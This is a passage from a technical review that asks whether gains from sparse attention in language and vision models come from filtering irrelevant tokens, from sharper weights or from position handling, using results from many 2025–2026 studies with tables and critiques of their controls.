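Gollapudi and colleagues argue that the model still finds the correct document but can't pass the information on. For each head, they scored a document by the highest score the head gave any of its tokens. When they added these scores over all the heads in layer 19, the correct document ranked first for 97% of queries with 500 documents and 1% with 10,000. But at every collection size, at least one head ranked the correct document first for practically every query.

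That second figure could be an artefact of ties. Every document begins with the same token at the same position, so this token has the same key in each document. Six other heads in layer 19 act as attention sinks and give the correct document exactly a 1/N share of their weight, which suggests that they attend to this shared token. In such a head, all N documents tie for first place. If the count treats a tie as a success, the result will be close to 100% whether or not the head picks out the correct document. In a second BlockSearch model, built on SmolLM2-360M, the same measure fell to 15% or less with 10,000 documents.

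Checking whether the correct document ranks near the top, rather than first, gives more convincing evidence that some information survives. Adding the scores of all the heads in layer 16 put the correct document among the top 256 of 10,000 for 96% of queries, and among the top 32 for 84%. The heads together could produce a useful shortlist, even though they almost never ranked the correct document first.

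### Removal and sharpening in the same model

Gollapudi and colleagues tried three remedies. The first adds a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which works like an attention sink with no value vector. Every weight in a head is then multiplied by the same factor,

g = Z / (Z + e^b)

where Z is the sum of the exponentials and b is the learned constant. A head whose scores are all low adds less to the residual stream, but the ratio of evidence to noise in its output doesn't change. The second remedy is SSMax, with its logarithmic scaling of the scores. The third, called routing, uses the layer-16 ranking to keep 256 documents and hides the rest from layer 17 onwards.

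| Model | MS MARCO, 10,000 documents | Natural Questions, 8,607 | HotpotQA, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlockSearch | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| With learned sink | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| With SSMax | 16.5% | 30.3% | 56.8% |
| With routing | 18.8% | 34.6% | 78.5% |
| With SSMax and routing | 20.5% | 34.3% | 72.5% |
| Embedding retriever | 20.2% | 39.6% | 79.5% |

The last row shows results for a conventional search model of the same size, which represents each document as one vector. Its low score on MS MARCO shows how difficult the hard negatives are even without dilution.

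Sharpening alone, with SSMax, achieves 88% of the gain from removal by routing on both MS MARCO and Natural Questions, and 72% on HotpotQA. The three best versions answered 66, 75 and 82 of the 400 MS MARCO queries correctly, and differences that small could easily be chance. On HotpotQA, however, routing answered 87 more queries correctly than SSMax, so removal has a clear advantage there. Adding routing to SSMax also helped on LIMIT, which requires matching exact words in short biographies. With 5,000 biographies, accuracy rose from 5.4% to 14.9%.

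The learned sink's failure suggests that the model needs a better ratio of evidence to noise, since reducing a diluted head's output barely improves the answer. In the reported test, the sink's constant was active only during training, but switching it on during evaluation raised the MS MARCO score only from 2.5% to 2.8%.

Gollapudi and colleagues trained a new model with SSMax but applied routing to the finished BlockSearch model, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Some of the recovery with SSMax could come from the weights that the model learned alongside it. Multiplying the original model's scores, with no further training, would rule this out.

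Besides setting weights to zero, routing combines the rankings of all the heads in layer 16 and applies the result to every later head, including heads that would have given more weight to a wrong document. Gollapudi and colleagues acknowledge that this brings back a separate retrieval step inside the model. SSMax has no such step, so each head uses only its own scores. At 10,000 documents, SSMax raised the correct document's weight in the retrieval heads 11-fold, but only to about 2%, because the scores of strong distractors grew as well. The extra gain on HotpotQA may come from pooling information across heads. Letting each head select its own 256 documents would test this.

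Like BlockSearch, Gemini-3-flash collapsed, falling from 95.0% with 500 MS MARCO documents to 16.2% with 10,000. It is a commercial model that received no training for the task. Outside researchers can't examine its attention heads, so dilution is only one possible cause of its collapse.

### A random mask and a temperature control in CLIP

The clearest published comparison of random removal, sharpening and selective removal is a study of images, *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). CLIP is a model that matches pictures with captions. It divides a picture into patches, which serve as tokens. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues used CLIP's patch vectors to label the objects in a scene. They changed only the attention function in the last layer and left the trained weights alone.

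Their sparse version replaces softmax with a mild form of entmax, which can set weights to exactly zero. One control dropped the same number of patches at random. Another kept every patch and halved the softmax temperature, which doubles the scores. The table gives the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two versions of CLIP.

| Last-layer attention | Smaller CLIP, Pascal VOC | Smaller CLIP, Pascal Context | Larger CLIP, Pascal VOC | Larger CLIP, Pascal Context |
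|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 13.44 | 8.02 | 6.06 | 3.83 |
| Random mask | 13.38 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 3.81 |
| Softmax, half temperature | 19.41 | 9.70 | 8.89 | 5.67 |
| Entmax | 21.75 | 10.16 | 10.88 | 6.63 |

The random mask ties with softmax, as the break-even rule predicts, so the gain doesn't come from having fewer patches to read. Sharpening alone produces 59 to 79% of entmax's gain in these four comparisons. Sharpening does worse on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 kinds of object, where it slightly lowered the smaller model's score while entmax slightly raised it.

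Zohra and colleagues credit entmax's threshold for the remaining gain, but the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of removing patches. Entmax sets some weights to zero and also changes the ratios between the weights it keeps. The comparison also includes only one temperature, and another might have done better. A run that kept the patches entmax chose but gave them ordinary softmax weights would separate the two effects.

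The amount of misplaced attention predicts where sparsity helps. When the researchers computed attention scores by comparing value vectors with one another, the smaller model already put most of its attention on patches of the right class, and entmax lowered its Pascal VOC score from 45.3 to 42.5. In the larger model, this attention was more spread out, and entmax raised the score from 24.6 to 30.9. This pattern supports the denoising explanation better than the average gain does, because filtering should help only when the model attends to irrelevant patches.

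It also has the same problem of a weak baseline. For the smaller model, softmax with value comparisons scored higher on all three labelling datasets than any of the entmax versions in the main comparison, so improving the scores helped more than filtering out poor ones. The result can't be applied directly to language models, because the inputs are images of a few hundred patches and the model has a sparse last layer and no long text to search.

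### The same controls in language models

Studies of language models that use a random mask or change only the temperature are hard to find, and none of those below starts from a case where sparse attention improved accuracy on a long-context task. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) compared learned and random gates in a 31-million-parameter transformer, using texts of 512 tokens. The gates multiply each attention weight by a number between 0 and 1.

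With the dense-trained model frozen, learned gates gave a perplexity of 37.3, the same as dense attention, while random gates gave 46.9. The learned gates could match dense attention by staying open, so this result shows that they kept useful tokens but that suppressing the others gained almost nothing. Using an oracle to select the 64 highest-weighted tokens raised perplexity to 46.0, while in Qwen3-1.7B the same selection raised it only from 11.52 to 11.57.

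When the small model trained together with its gates, learned gates did only slightly better than random ones (48.7 versus 49.8), and both did far worse than dense attention. Aquino-Michaels attributes this to the model adapting to whatever mask it receives. Partial fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B is consistent with this explanation. The gap between random and learned gates shrank from 31.6 to 6.9 as the number of attention layers free to adapt rose from zero to eight out of 28.

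When a sparse-trained model such as NSA beats a dense baseline, a working selector doesn't prove that the choice of tokens produced the gain, because the model might have adapted nearly as well to random choices. Aquino-Michaels proposes testing this by replacing NSA's selection with a random one while keeping its summaries and its window of recent tokens. The small gates here selected individual tokens, so methods that select whole blocks may behave differently.

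Training with random masks also showed no sign of the regularisation that DropAttention achieved. Aquino-Michaels trained the small model with a new random mask at every step and then ran it with dense attention. Its perplexity was 78.2, more than twice that of the ordinary model. The mask was meant to drop seven tokens in eight, so a milder version might still help.

*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) found that the choice of tokens did matter during training. On small synthetic tasks, models whose masks depended on the input's content matched those with full attention, and they did better on ListOps, a test of nested list operations. Models with fixed masks often failed to learn even the training examples. But a fixed mask can permanently block some connections, so it is a harsher control than a fresh random mask.

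*Learning to Focus* (2025) covers the opposite case, in which the model keeps every token and only the sharpness of its attention changes. It describes language models trained with a lower softmax temperature, either fixed in advance or learned. These models did better than standard transformers at retrieval, at answering from retrieved documents and at learning from examples in a long prompt. They improved without removing any tokens, although gains on these tasks are often attributed to filtering. Because the lower temperature was part of training, these results don't show how sharpening would affect a dense model that has already been trained.

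When a method changes the prompt as well as the mask, it needs a control that changes only the prompt. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives models instructions for choosing which parts of the context to read, and they attend to about half of the earlier tokens. A second run uses the same instructions with full attention, which isolates the effect of the mask. Average accuracy over 15 tasks was modestly lower than that of the unmodified models, with a smaller loss in larger models, so there was no overall gain to attribute to the mask.

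### Context denoising training

Training can also target irrelevant tokens without removing them. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective*, began with a synthetic task in which they knew which sentences supported the answer. Llama-3.1-8B put a lot of attention on irrelevant text even when it answered correctly. Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight separated relevant from irrelevant text much better than the weight alone. The gradient measures how much a small change in the weight would change the model's error, so the product is closer to relevance in the causal sense.

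Computing these gradients takes too much memory for long texts, so their method, context denoising training, uses a cheaper substitute. It runs each training text through the model and finds the gradient of the loss with respect to every token's embedding, the vector with which the token enters the first layer. Tokens whose gradient is shorter than average count as noise. The method then changes only their embeddings:

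e′ = e − ηβ∇L

where η is the learning rate, β sets the strength and ∇L is the gradient for that token. The model trains on the altered text in the usual way. At inference it uses ordinary dense attention.

Calling this step denoising is partly an analogy. Subtracting a gradient moves an embedding in the direction that lowers the loss, so the altered token remains in the context but becomes slightly more helpful for predicting the text. On the synthetic task, a similar change increased attention on the critical tokens about tenfold and slightly reduced it on irrelevant ones. The critical tokens included misleading facts meant to interfere with the answer, so the method doesn't remove the strongest distractors.

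The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on LongBench-E, a version of LongBench with 12 tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same source data.

| Method | Questions on one document | Questions on several documents | Summaries | Learning from examples | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.58 | 45.19 | 30.30 | 61.73 | 57.26 | 48.61 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.23 | 44.86 | 30.39 | 61.96 | 57.14 | 48.72 |
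| Context denoising training | 50.11 | 46.04 | 30.34 | 62.49 | 65.64 | 50.92 |
| FlexPrefill (sparse attention) | 47.02 | 45.55 | 27.37 | 60.97 | 55.97 | 47.38 |
| XAttention (sparse attention) | 48.32 | 45.60 | 26.93 | 61.83 | 56.39 | 47.81 |

Code completion accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2.3-point gain over the original model. The other four categories improved by an average of 0.8 points. The code gain didn't recur when the researchers trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose code score rose only from 69.32 to 69.44. Code scores depend heavily on the format of the output, so the code gain needs to be checked against what the model wrote.

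The gains on RULER are smaller but harder to attribute to format. At 128,000 tokens, the instruct model's score rose from 76.7 to 78.7 with context denoising training and to 77.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. On BABILong, which hides the facts needed for a chain of reasoning inside long texts, the model's average rose from 40.7 to 43.3 with context denoising training and to 41.5 with ordinary fine-tuning.

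Both training-free sparse methods, which remove tokens, scored below the original model on average, although each did slightly better on questions about several documents. Training the model to handle those tokens instead raised the average on the same benchmark. Tang, Ji and colleagues' method would need its own random control to show that the benefit comes from identifying noise. The control would apply the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen embeddings. If it scored as well, the small improvement to the input would explain the gain, regardless of which tokens received it.

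## Ruling out context lengths the model was not trained on

Some of the largest reported gains from sparse attention occur on texts longer than any the model was trained on. Dense attention can fail on these texts because they contain distances between tokens that never occurred in training, even if irrelevant content does no harm. A sparse model may avoid this problem by attending only across familiar distances. If this explains a gain, a dense model that handles position better should achieve the same gain without dropping any tokens.

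Most language models represent position with rotary position encoding, or RoPE. As Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *LM-Infinite*, RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point on a plane. It rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. Position then affects the dot product of a query and a key only through the distance between the two tokens.

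With vectors of 64 numbers and the usual speeds, the fastest pair completes a circle about every six tokens, while the slowest needs about 47,000. Training on texts of 1,024 tokens rotates the slowest pair by only 8 degrees. A text of 4,096 tokens rotates it by 31 degrees, and the model was not trained on most of those angles. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that just past a context window of 2,048 tokens, the attention weights changed sharply, and heads lost their attention sinks and their usual preference for nearby tokens.

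### Fixed patterns at four times the training length

*Depth-Staggered Fibonacci Spacing for Sparse Attention* (Capps, 2026) trained 21 sparse models and one dense model with the same recipe. Each had 60 million parameters and 16 layers and was trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. In the sparse models, each query attends to its own token, the 6 to 12 tokens just before it, and tokens at Fibonacci distances (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on up to 987). A factor in each layer stretches or compresses these distances. The factor is 1 in every layer (fixed), is learned, or rises from 0.5 in the first layer to 1.5 in the last (staggered). A shuffled version assigns the staggered factors to the layers in a different order, and a control uses powers of two instead of Fibonacci numbers.

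The table shows perplexity on web text, where lower is better.

| Attention | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 33.37 | 49.15 | 100.36 | +201% |
| Fibonacci, staggered | 42.02 | 41.65 | 41.45 | −1.3% |
| Fibonacci, shuffled | 42.09 | 42.53 | 43.25 | +2.8% |
| Fibonacci, learned | 43.70 | 43.34 | 43.15 | −1.3% |
| Fibonacci, fixed | 44.08 | 43.74 | 43.56 | −1.2% |
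| Powers of two, fixed | 44.78 | 44.98 | 49.86 | +11.3% |

Dense attention is best at the training length, where the best sparse model has 26% higher perplexity. At 4,096 tokens, dense attention is far worse than every sparse model. The sparse models' advantage at that length can't come from filtering out irrelevant content, because their attention patterns are the same whatever the text contains and so drop relevant tokens as readily as irrelevant ones.

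Capps attributes the result to the use of distances that occurred in training, and the best evidence is the pattern in which each query reads tokens at power-of-two distances. As the text grows, this pattern adds the distances 1,024 and 2,048, which never occurred in training. Perplexity rises by 11%, even though each query reads at most two more tokens.

Unseen distances don't explain every row, though. A factor of 1.5 turns the longest Fibonacci distance into 1,480. By the same calculation, seven layers of the staggered model read at one unseen distance in longer texts, yet its perplexity improved slightly. The shuffled model, which uses the same distances in different layers, got slightly worse. Each model was trained only once, so these small differences may be noise.

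Staggering also lowered perplexity at the training length, from 43.18 to 42.08 over three runs. The improvement was about equal for early and late tokens, which suggests it didn't come from attending to more distant tokens. The learned factors hardly changed from their starting values.

Capps used plain RoPE, and notes that methods for extending dense models to longer texts would reduce the collapse. The comparison also doesn't control for the number of tokens each head attends to. At 4,096 tokens, a dense head divides its attention among up to four times as many tokens as it ever did in training, while a sparse head still attends to fewer than 30.

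### Unseen positions and an unseen number of tokens

Dilution can therefore hurt a dense model in a long text even if every distance between tokens occurred in training. To test the effect of unseen positions alone, a researcher can keep the number of tokens each query attends to constant and move those tokens further away. To test the effect of the number of tokens alone, the researcher can keep dense attention but renumber the tokens so that no distance exceeds those in training.

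Han and colleagues tested both changes, separately and together, in LLaMA-7B, which was trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. When they capped every distance at the training maximum, the model's loss rose steadily as the text grew. When they let each query read only the first few tokens and the most recent 2,048, the loss rose sharply just past the training length, because the first tokens were still at unfamiliar distances. Only the two changes together kept the loss fairly level. The cap is an imperfect control because it places every far token at the same distance, which doesn't happen in training either. BlockSearch, which restarts its position numbers in every document, gives cleaner evidence that a growing number of tokens can by itself harm performance.

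In *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the two factors independently. They trained both dense and sparse models with RoPE and with a variant called HoPE. Each model had 345 million parameters and was trained on 8,000-token texts. Their sparse method, HiLS, learns a summary of each 64-token chunk. Each query reads the 32 best-matching chunks and a window of about 512 recent tokens, whatever the context length. HoPE rotates only the pairs of dimensions that complete a full circle within the training length and gives the others no position information, so longer texts introduce no new angles. The table shows accuracy at finding a single needle.

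| Attention and position encoding | 8K | 16K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, RoPE | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse, RoPE | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense, HoPE | 100 | 99 | 72 | 0 |
| Sparse, HoPE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

At 16,000 tokens, position encoding accounts for almost all of the difference. Sparse attention adds one point with HoPE, but a reader who compared only the first and last rows would attribute a 100-point gain to it.

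At 32,000 tokens and beyond, sparse attention is more accurate than dense attention with the same position encoding. Part of this advantage seems to come from attending to fewer tokens. A simpler selector, which keeps the chunks that receive the most weight under dense attention, scored 98 at 32,000 tokens and 46 at 128,000. The learned summaries must account for the rest of the advantage.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) also finds that sparse weights help far beyond the training length. On an associative-recall task at 256 times that length, softmax scored 80.2%, while a version of entmax that rescales its scores reached 96.4%. Rescaling helped keep the largest weights high, and setting other weights to exactly zero helped further.

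### Recursive Sparse Attention

*Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at up to 2 million tokens after training it on texts of 32,000 tokens. Its method, RecSA, groups the context into a tree in which each node summarises 16 smaller ones. For each query, RecSA starts at the top, opens the 256 best nodes at each level, and ends with at most 4,096 individual tokens. It numbers the candidates at each level consecutively, ignoring the text it skipped, so the distance between positions never exceeds 4,095.

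The researchers also trained a dense model and one with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) on the same data. They ran each with two methods for extending context. YaRN slows the rotation of the slower pairs, while DCA divides the text into chunks and reassigns positions so that every distance stays within the trained range. The table gives average RULER scores.

| Context | Dense, YaRN | DSA, YaRN | Dense, DCA | DSA, DCA | RecSA |
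|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32K | 94.5 | 95.3 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| 131K | 80.0 | 80.5 | 78.5 | 77.5 | 83.3 |
| 262K | 48.3 | 57.1 | 68.4 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| 524K | 3.6 | 18.8 | 58.0 | 55.2 | 69.7 |
| 1M | 1.6 | 6.0 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 60.5 |

At 524,000 tokens, sparse attention beats dense attention by 15 points with YaRN but trails it by about 3 with DCA. The apparent benefit of DSA therefore depends on how the model handles position. At a million tokens, DSA with DCA drops about 99% of the context and still does no better than a dense model that reads all of it. The scores at that length come from only 16 prompts per task, but sparse attention with DCA also scored lower than dense attention at every other length past 32,000.

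RecSA does much better than DSA with DCA, although both keep distances within the range seen in training and read the same number of entries. Wang and colleagues conclude that keeping distances in this range doesn't by itself explain RecSA's lead. It is still necessary, because a version of RecSA with ordinary RoPE fell from 95.2 at 32,000 tokens to 1.0 at 131,000.

The lead isn't clear evidence for denoising either, because each query in RecSA still attends to summaries of the text it skips. A version trained without attending to these summaries averaged 70.4 at lengths from 131,000 to a million tokens, compared with 72.3 for the full method. If the skipped text contributed mainly noise, ignoring its summaries should have raised the score.

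### FreeSolo and hierarchical sparse attention

*FreeSolo* (Shi and Price, 2026) avoids unfamiliar distances by giving distant tokens no position encoding. Each head uses RoPE within a window of 512 tokens. From the rest of the text, it selects four groups of 32 tokens and attends to them by content alone. Shi and Price trained models on 4,096-token texts and tested them on RULER. The table shows average scores for the larger models, which have 723 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Raven-full is a variant of Raven, another design, and uses full attention without position encoding.

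| Model | Attention | Distant positions | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dense | RoPE | 46.3 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NSA | Sparse | RoPE | 40.7 | 24.8 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Raven-full | Dense | None | 41.4 | 33.7 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| FreeSolo | Sparse | None | 39.4 | 34.0 | 27.6 | 23.1 |

Performance collapses past the training length in both models with RoPE but declines slowly in the two without it. Sparse attention barely changes this pattern up to 16,000 tokens. Shi and Price attribute the slow decline to the absence of unfamiliar rotations, but add that extra tokens can still compete for selection. That competition may matter more in longer texts. FreeSolo scored 96 and Raven-full 48 on the easiest needle test at 256,000 tokens.

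In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*, Leng, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 240 million parameters on 4,096-token texts, then tested retrieval in texts of up to 32 million tokens. The best model averaged 84.9 on three RULER tasks at 32,000 tokens and 79.8 at 32 million. A dense Llama-style model with YaRN scored 0 at 32,000 tokens.

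Leng and colleagues credit three features: a small network that encodes each chunk, a separate path for adding retrieved information to the residual stream, and strict selection during training. To test strict selection, they trained one model to select 8 chunks and another to select 64, enough to cover a whole training text. The 64-chunk model was more accurate at 4,096 tokens (93.9 against 87.9) and at a million tokens, and the 8-chunk model was more accurate only at 8 million. Strict selection may therefore help a model handle a very large number of competing chunks, but it lowered accuracy on texts of ordinary length.

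### Checking for a gain within the training length

The simplest test is whether the gain survives within the dense model's training length, where the model was trained on every distance and number of tokens. The gain does not survive in Capps's sparse models or in FreeSolo at the larger size. At 32,000 tokens, RecSA only ties with dense attention. Leng and colleagues' best model leads its dense baseline by 2.9 points at 4,096 tokens, but the whole lead comes from one of the three tasks.

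HiLS passes this test on one task, variable tracking, which requires following a chain of assignments. At 8,000 tokens it scored 72, while the dense models scored 34 to 39. Hu and colleagues suggest that filtering out irrelevant context reduces noise, and that averaging keys into a summary cancels some of it. But the simpler selector, which reads just as few tokens, scored only 23. Dropping tokens was evidently not enough, and the gain depends on how HiLS learns to summarise and weight its chunks.

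Training on longer texts can also make this test misleading. After Hu and colleagues continued training on 256,000-token texts, HiLS scored 79 on retrieving several keys at that length, while a dense HoPE model scored 30. But the dense model's score on the same task at 8,000 tokens had fallen from 98 to 19 during the extra training, while HiLS fell only from 95 to 87. The dense model had lost much of the skill even in short texts, so the gap at 256,000 tokens is weak evidence about filtering.

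Comparing models well inside the training length, as well as at its limit, is safer because training includes few examples of the longest distances between tokens. In a text of L tokens, only a quarter of token pairs are more than L/2 apart, and 1% are more than 0.9L apart. FreeSolo's smaller model, with 341 million parameters, beat its dense baseline by 9.9 points at 4,096 tokens but by 4.6 at half that length. If a gain shrinks at shorter lengths or appears only beyond the training length, the next comparison should be with a dense model whose token distances stay within the trained range.

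## Finding the tasks where the dropped tokens were needed

Dropping tokens can help only if the answer doesn't depend on them, and tasks differ greatly in how much of the text they need. Most test suites average scores across different kinds of tasks, and the average can look steady even when the score on one task collapses.

### Six methods on nine tasks

Nawrot and colleagues compared six training-free methods on nine models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The prompts had 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and two methods were also tested at 128,000 tokens on Qwen and Llama. Sparsity, the share of query-key pairs that a method skips, went up to 95%.

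| Method | Stage | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical-Slash | Prefilling | Some tokens for every query to read, plus tokens at chosen distances behind each query |
| FlexPrefill | Prefilling | The same, but each head keeps enough to reach a target share of its attention |
| Block-Sparse | Prefilling | The best-matching blocks of 16 keys for each block of 16 queries |
| SnapKV | Decoding | Tokens that the end of the prompt attends to (it deletes the rest permanently) |
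| Ada-SnapKV | Decoding | The same, with larger budgets for some heads |
| Quest | Decoding | Pages of 16 tokens, which it selects again at every step |

In the version published in July 2026, Nawrot and colleagues say the prefilling methods don't select tokens separately for each query because estimating the importance of every token for every query takes too much computation, and because no available software turns such fine-grained sparsity into an actual speedup.

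The nine tasks are sorted by scope (how much of the text the answer needs) and dispersion (how hard the needed text is to locate).

| What the answer depends on | Tasks | Sparsity at which accuracy suffers |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | Three sets of questions, each about one numbered document | Little loss even at 95% |
| Several separate facts | Values of 4 keys among many similar ones; 16 questions about chapters of a story | Substantial loss at 80–90% |
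| Linked facts | Chains of variable assignments; the item a character acquired just before another | 50–67% with some methods |
| The whole text | The 10 most frequent words in a list; the 3 chapters in which nobody buys anything | 50–67% with some methods |

Word counting loses accuracy early as tokens are dropped because it needs the whole list. Variable tracking also loses accuracy early, but it needs only a few lines, so a selector that found them could drop the rest. HiLS, which learns how to select during training, beat dense attention on this task by a wide margin, so the early losses probably come from poor selection. A comparison of two other methods also suggests this. Vertical-Slash did better at locating single facts, but Block-Sparse did better on variable tracking because it can select different keys for each block of queries.

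When a prompt contains 16 questions, each answer depends on different tokens. SnapKV chooses which tokens to keep before the answer begins and can't recover the ones it deletes. Quest can select new pages for each question, and it generally tolerated higher sparsity than the other methods. However, it did worse than Ada-SnapKV when the keys were random strings. Nawrot and colleagues think random strings produce key vectors that are hard to tell apart, and that grouping them into pages makes this worse. The losses in multi-key retrieval at 512,000 tokens fit this explanation.

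If a method lost 27 points on one of the nine tasks and nothing on the others, its average would fall by only 3 points. Averaging can also hide differences between models. At 95% sparsity, Qwen 2.5-72B lost 20 points on two easy retrieval tasks and the 7B model lost 50. On two hard tasks, variable tracking and finding the chapters without purchases, the 72B model lost 21 points and the 7B model only 3. Averaged over all tasks, model size seemed to make no difference.

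Nawrot and colleagues attribute the reversal to sparse attention limiting how much information a model can combine, which matters most when a task is already difficult for the model. A simpler explanation is that the 7B model did poorly on the hard tasks with dense attention, so its scores had little room to fall. If a model can't do a task with dense attention, getting the same score with sparse attention doesn't show whether the dropped tokens were needed.

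At the same sparsity, scores fell less on longer prompts. At 95%, they fell by about 33% with 16,000 tokens, 26% with 32,000 and 20% with 64,000. But a fixed percentage keeps more tokens in a longer prompt. When about 1,600 tokens were kept, scores fell by roughly 20% at 16,000 tokens and 26% at 32,000, so a selector that keeps a fixed number of tokens lowers scores more as the prompt grows.

### Many small weights can add up

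Keeping only the highest-weighted tokens can discard a large part of a head's attention. When Fan and Tan kept the 32 highest-weighted of 1,024 tokens in GPT-2, the 992 dropped tokens accounted for a fifth of the attention. Their average weight was 0.0002, compared with 0.025 for the tokens kept.

The share of attention lost also grew slightly with context length. With a budget equal to the square root of the context length, perfect ranking discarded 0.17 of the attention at 64 tokens and 0.20 at 1,024, averaged over all of GPT-2's heads on eight Wikipedia texts. Fan and Tan didn't test how the truncation affected the model's predictions, so their results don't show whether the model needed the discarded attention.

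Desai, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue in *vAttention* that it often does. A head's output is N/D, where D is the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens and N is the same sum with each term multiplied by that token's value vector.

If a few terms dominate, keeping those terms approximates both sums well. If thousands of terms are of similar size, the top tokens leave out much of the total, but a random sample can estimate it. The vAttention method therefore keeps a set F of tokens, made up of the first, the most recent and the highest-scoring ones. From the n tokens that remain, it draws a random sample R of b tokens and scales up their contribution:

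D ≈ Σ exp(sⱼ) over F + (n/b) Σ exp(sⱼ) over R

It estimates N in the same way. The error in D stays below a fraction ε with probability 1 − δ if

b ≥ (z n σ / εD)²

where σ is the standard deviation of exp(sⱼ) among the remaining tokens and z is 1.96 when δ is 5%.

Suppose 30,000 remaining tokens have exponentials with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and together make up 30% of D. A random sample of about 140 of them would be enough to estimate D to within 5% in 95% of cases. A method that only kept top tokens would have to keep more than 10,000 of them to reduce the discarded mass to 5% of D. Estimating N usually takes a larger sample, because the value vectors vary too. The formula also holds only if no single remaining token dominates. A sample of 140 has about one chance in 200 of including any particular token, so it can't reliably make up for a selector that misses the evidence.

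Desai and colleagues tested vAttention on seven of the harder RULER tasks with 32,000 tokens of context. Every sparse version read 10% of the tokens. HashAttention is a practical selector that compares short binary codes for queries and keys.

| Model | Dense | Oracle | Oracle with sample | HashAttention | HashAttention with sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.74 | 87.18 | 88.61 | 81.94 | 86.56 |
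| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65.41 | 64.87 | 65.15 | 60.70 | 65.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.05 | 64.37 | 64.12 | 54.66 | 56.90 |

If the dropped tokens contributed mainly noise, adding a sample of them should lower accuracy. With oracle selection, accuracy rose in two of the three models, and in Llama it almost returned to the score with dense attention. With HashAttention, accuracy rose in all three, even though the sample used part of the budget for top tokens.

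Oracle selection beat dense attention only in Mistral, by 0.3 points. Mistral's score on one retrieval task rose from 20 to 34, but its scores on four other tasks fell. The spacing of the scores suggests 50 prompts per task, so that rise would come from seven prompts. In Llama, nearly all the loss from oracle selection came from two question-answering tasks, where scores fell from 80.5 to 73.5 and from 51.5 to 48.0. Sampling raised them to 79.5 and 51.5.

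The losses were larger on part of LongBench. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several passages, oracle selection lowered Llama's score by a quarter, from 31.1 to 23.3, and sampling raised it back to 30.6. The average over seven datasets fell only from 41.2 to 39.4, which obscures the loss on MuSiQue. Deshmukh and colleagues used 2WikiMQA, where oracle selection scored slightly above dense attention, and they might have reached a different conclusion with MuSiQue.

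Selectors that aim for a target share of the attention can also have trouble with small weights. If an attention sink holds 90% of a head's weight, a selector with a 95% target can stop after collecting half of the remaining weight. Nawrot and colleagues suggest this is why FlexPrefill did no better than Vertical-Slash, even though it adapts its budget to each head.

### Recall of the highest-weighted tokens

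Two selectors that keep the same number of tokens differ only in which tokens they keep. *CSAttention* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured recall, the share of the truly highest-weighted tokens that a selector keeps. On four LongBench tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy closely followed recall, especially at high sparsity.

Many selectors group the stored keys into clusters and compare each new query with the clusters. Song and colleagues show that queries and keys can occupy quite different regions of the vector space, which makes this comparison unreliable. CSAttention clusters the prompt's queries instead and records in advance which keys match each cluster. During decoding, it finds the clusters closest to the new query and looks up their keys.

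Using about 5% of the tokens, CSAttention averaged 52.0 on 14 LongBench datasets, compared with 52.4 for dense attention. Four other methods with a similar budget scored 49.8, 45.1, 43.1 and 41.8. A ten-point loss at 95% sparsity may therefore come from how a method selects tokens, and a different selector might avoid most of it. The weaker selectors also did well on some tasks. H2O, for example, scored 97 on passage retrieval, compared with 100 for dense attention, but only 40.0 on questions about Chinese documents, compared with 62.9.

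Better recall didn't remove the loss on summaries of government reports. CSAttention scored 0.7 to 1.7 points below dense attention in all three models tested, and NSA also scored below its dense baseline here. The differences are small, but we would expect them in a task that draws on the whole text.

On LongBench v2, CSAttention raised Llama's score on the longest documents from 30.6 to 32.4. Song and colleagues take this as a sign of better ability on long, complex tasks, but the gain amounts to two more correct answers.

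Recall doesn't fully explain the scores, though. Oracle selection has perfect recall, yet it scored 23.3 on MuSiQue with 10% of the tokens, while CSAttention scored 31.1 with 5%. The most likely cause is when sparse attention begins. Desai and colleagues process the documents densely but read the question with sparse attention. CSAttention uses sparse attention only after dense prefilling, which probably included the question.

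Desai and colleagues tested this difference with MagicPig, a method that samples tokens. On two retrieval tasks with many similar keys, it scored 94 and 90 when the model processed the question with dense attention, but 74 and 60 with sparse attention. On three single-needle tests, it scored at least 96 either way. They argue that a model that processes the question densely has already gathered the information it needs before it generates the first word of its answer.

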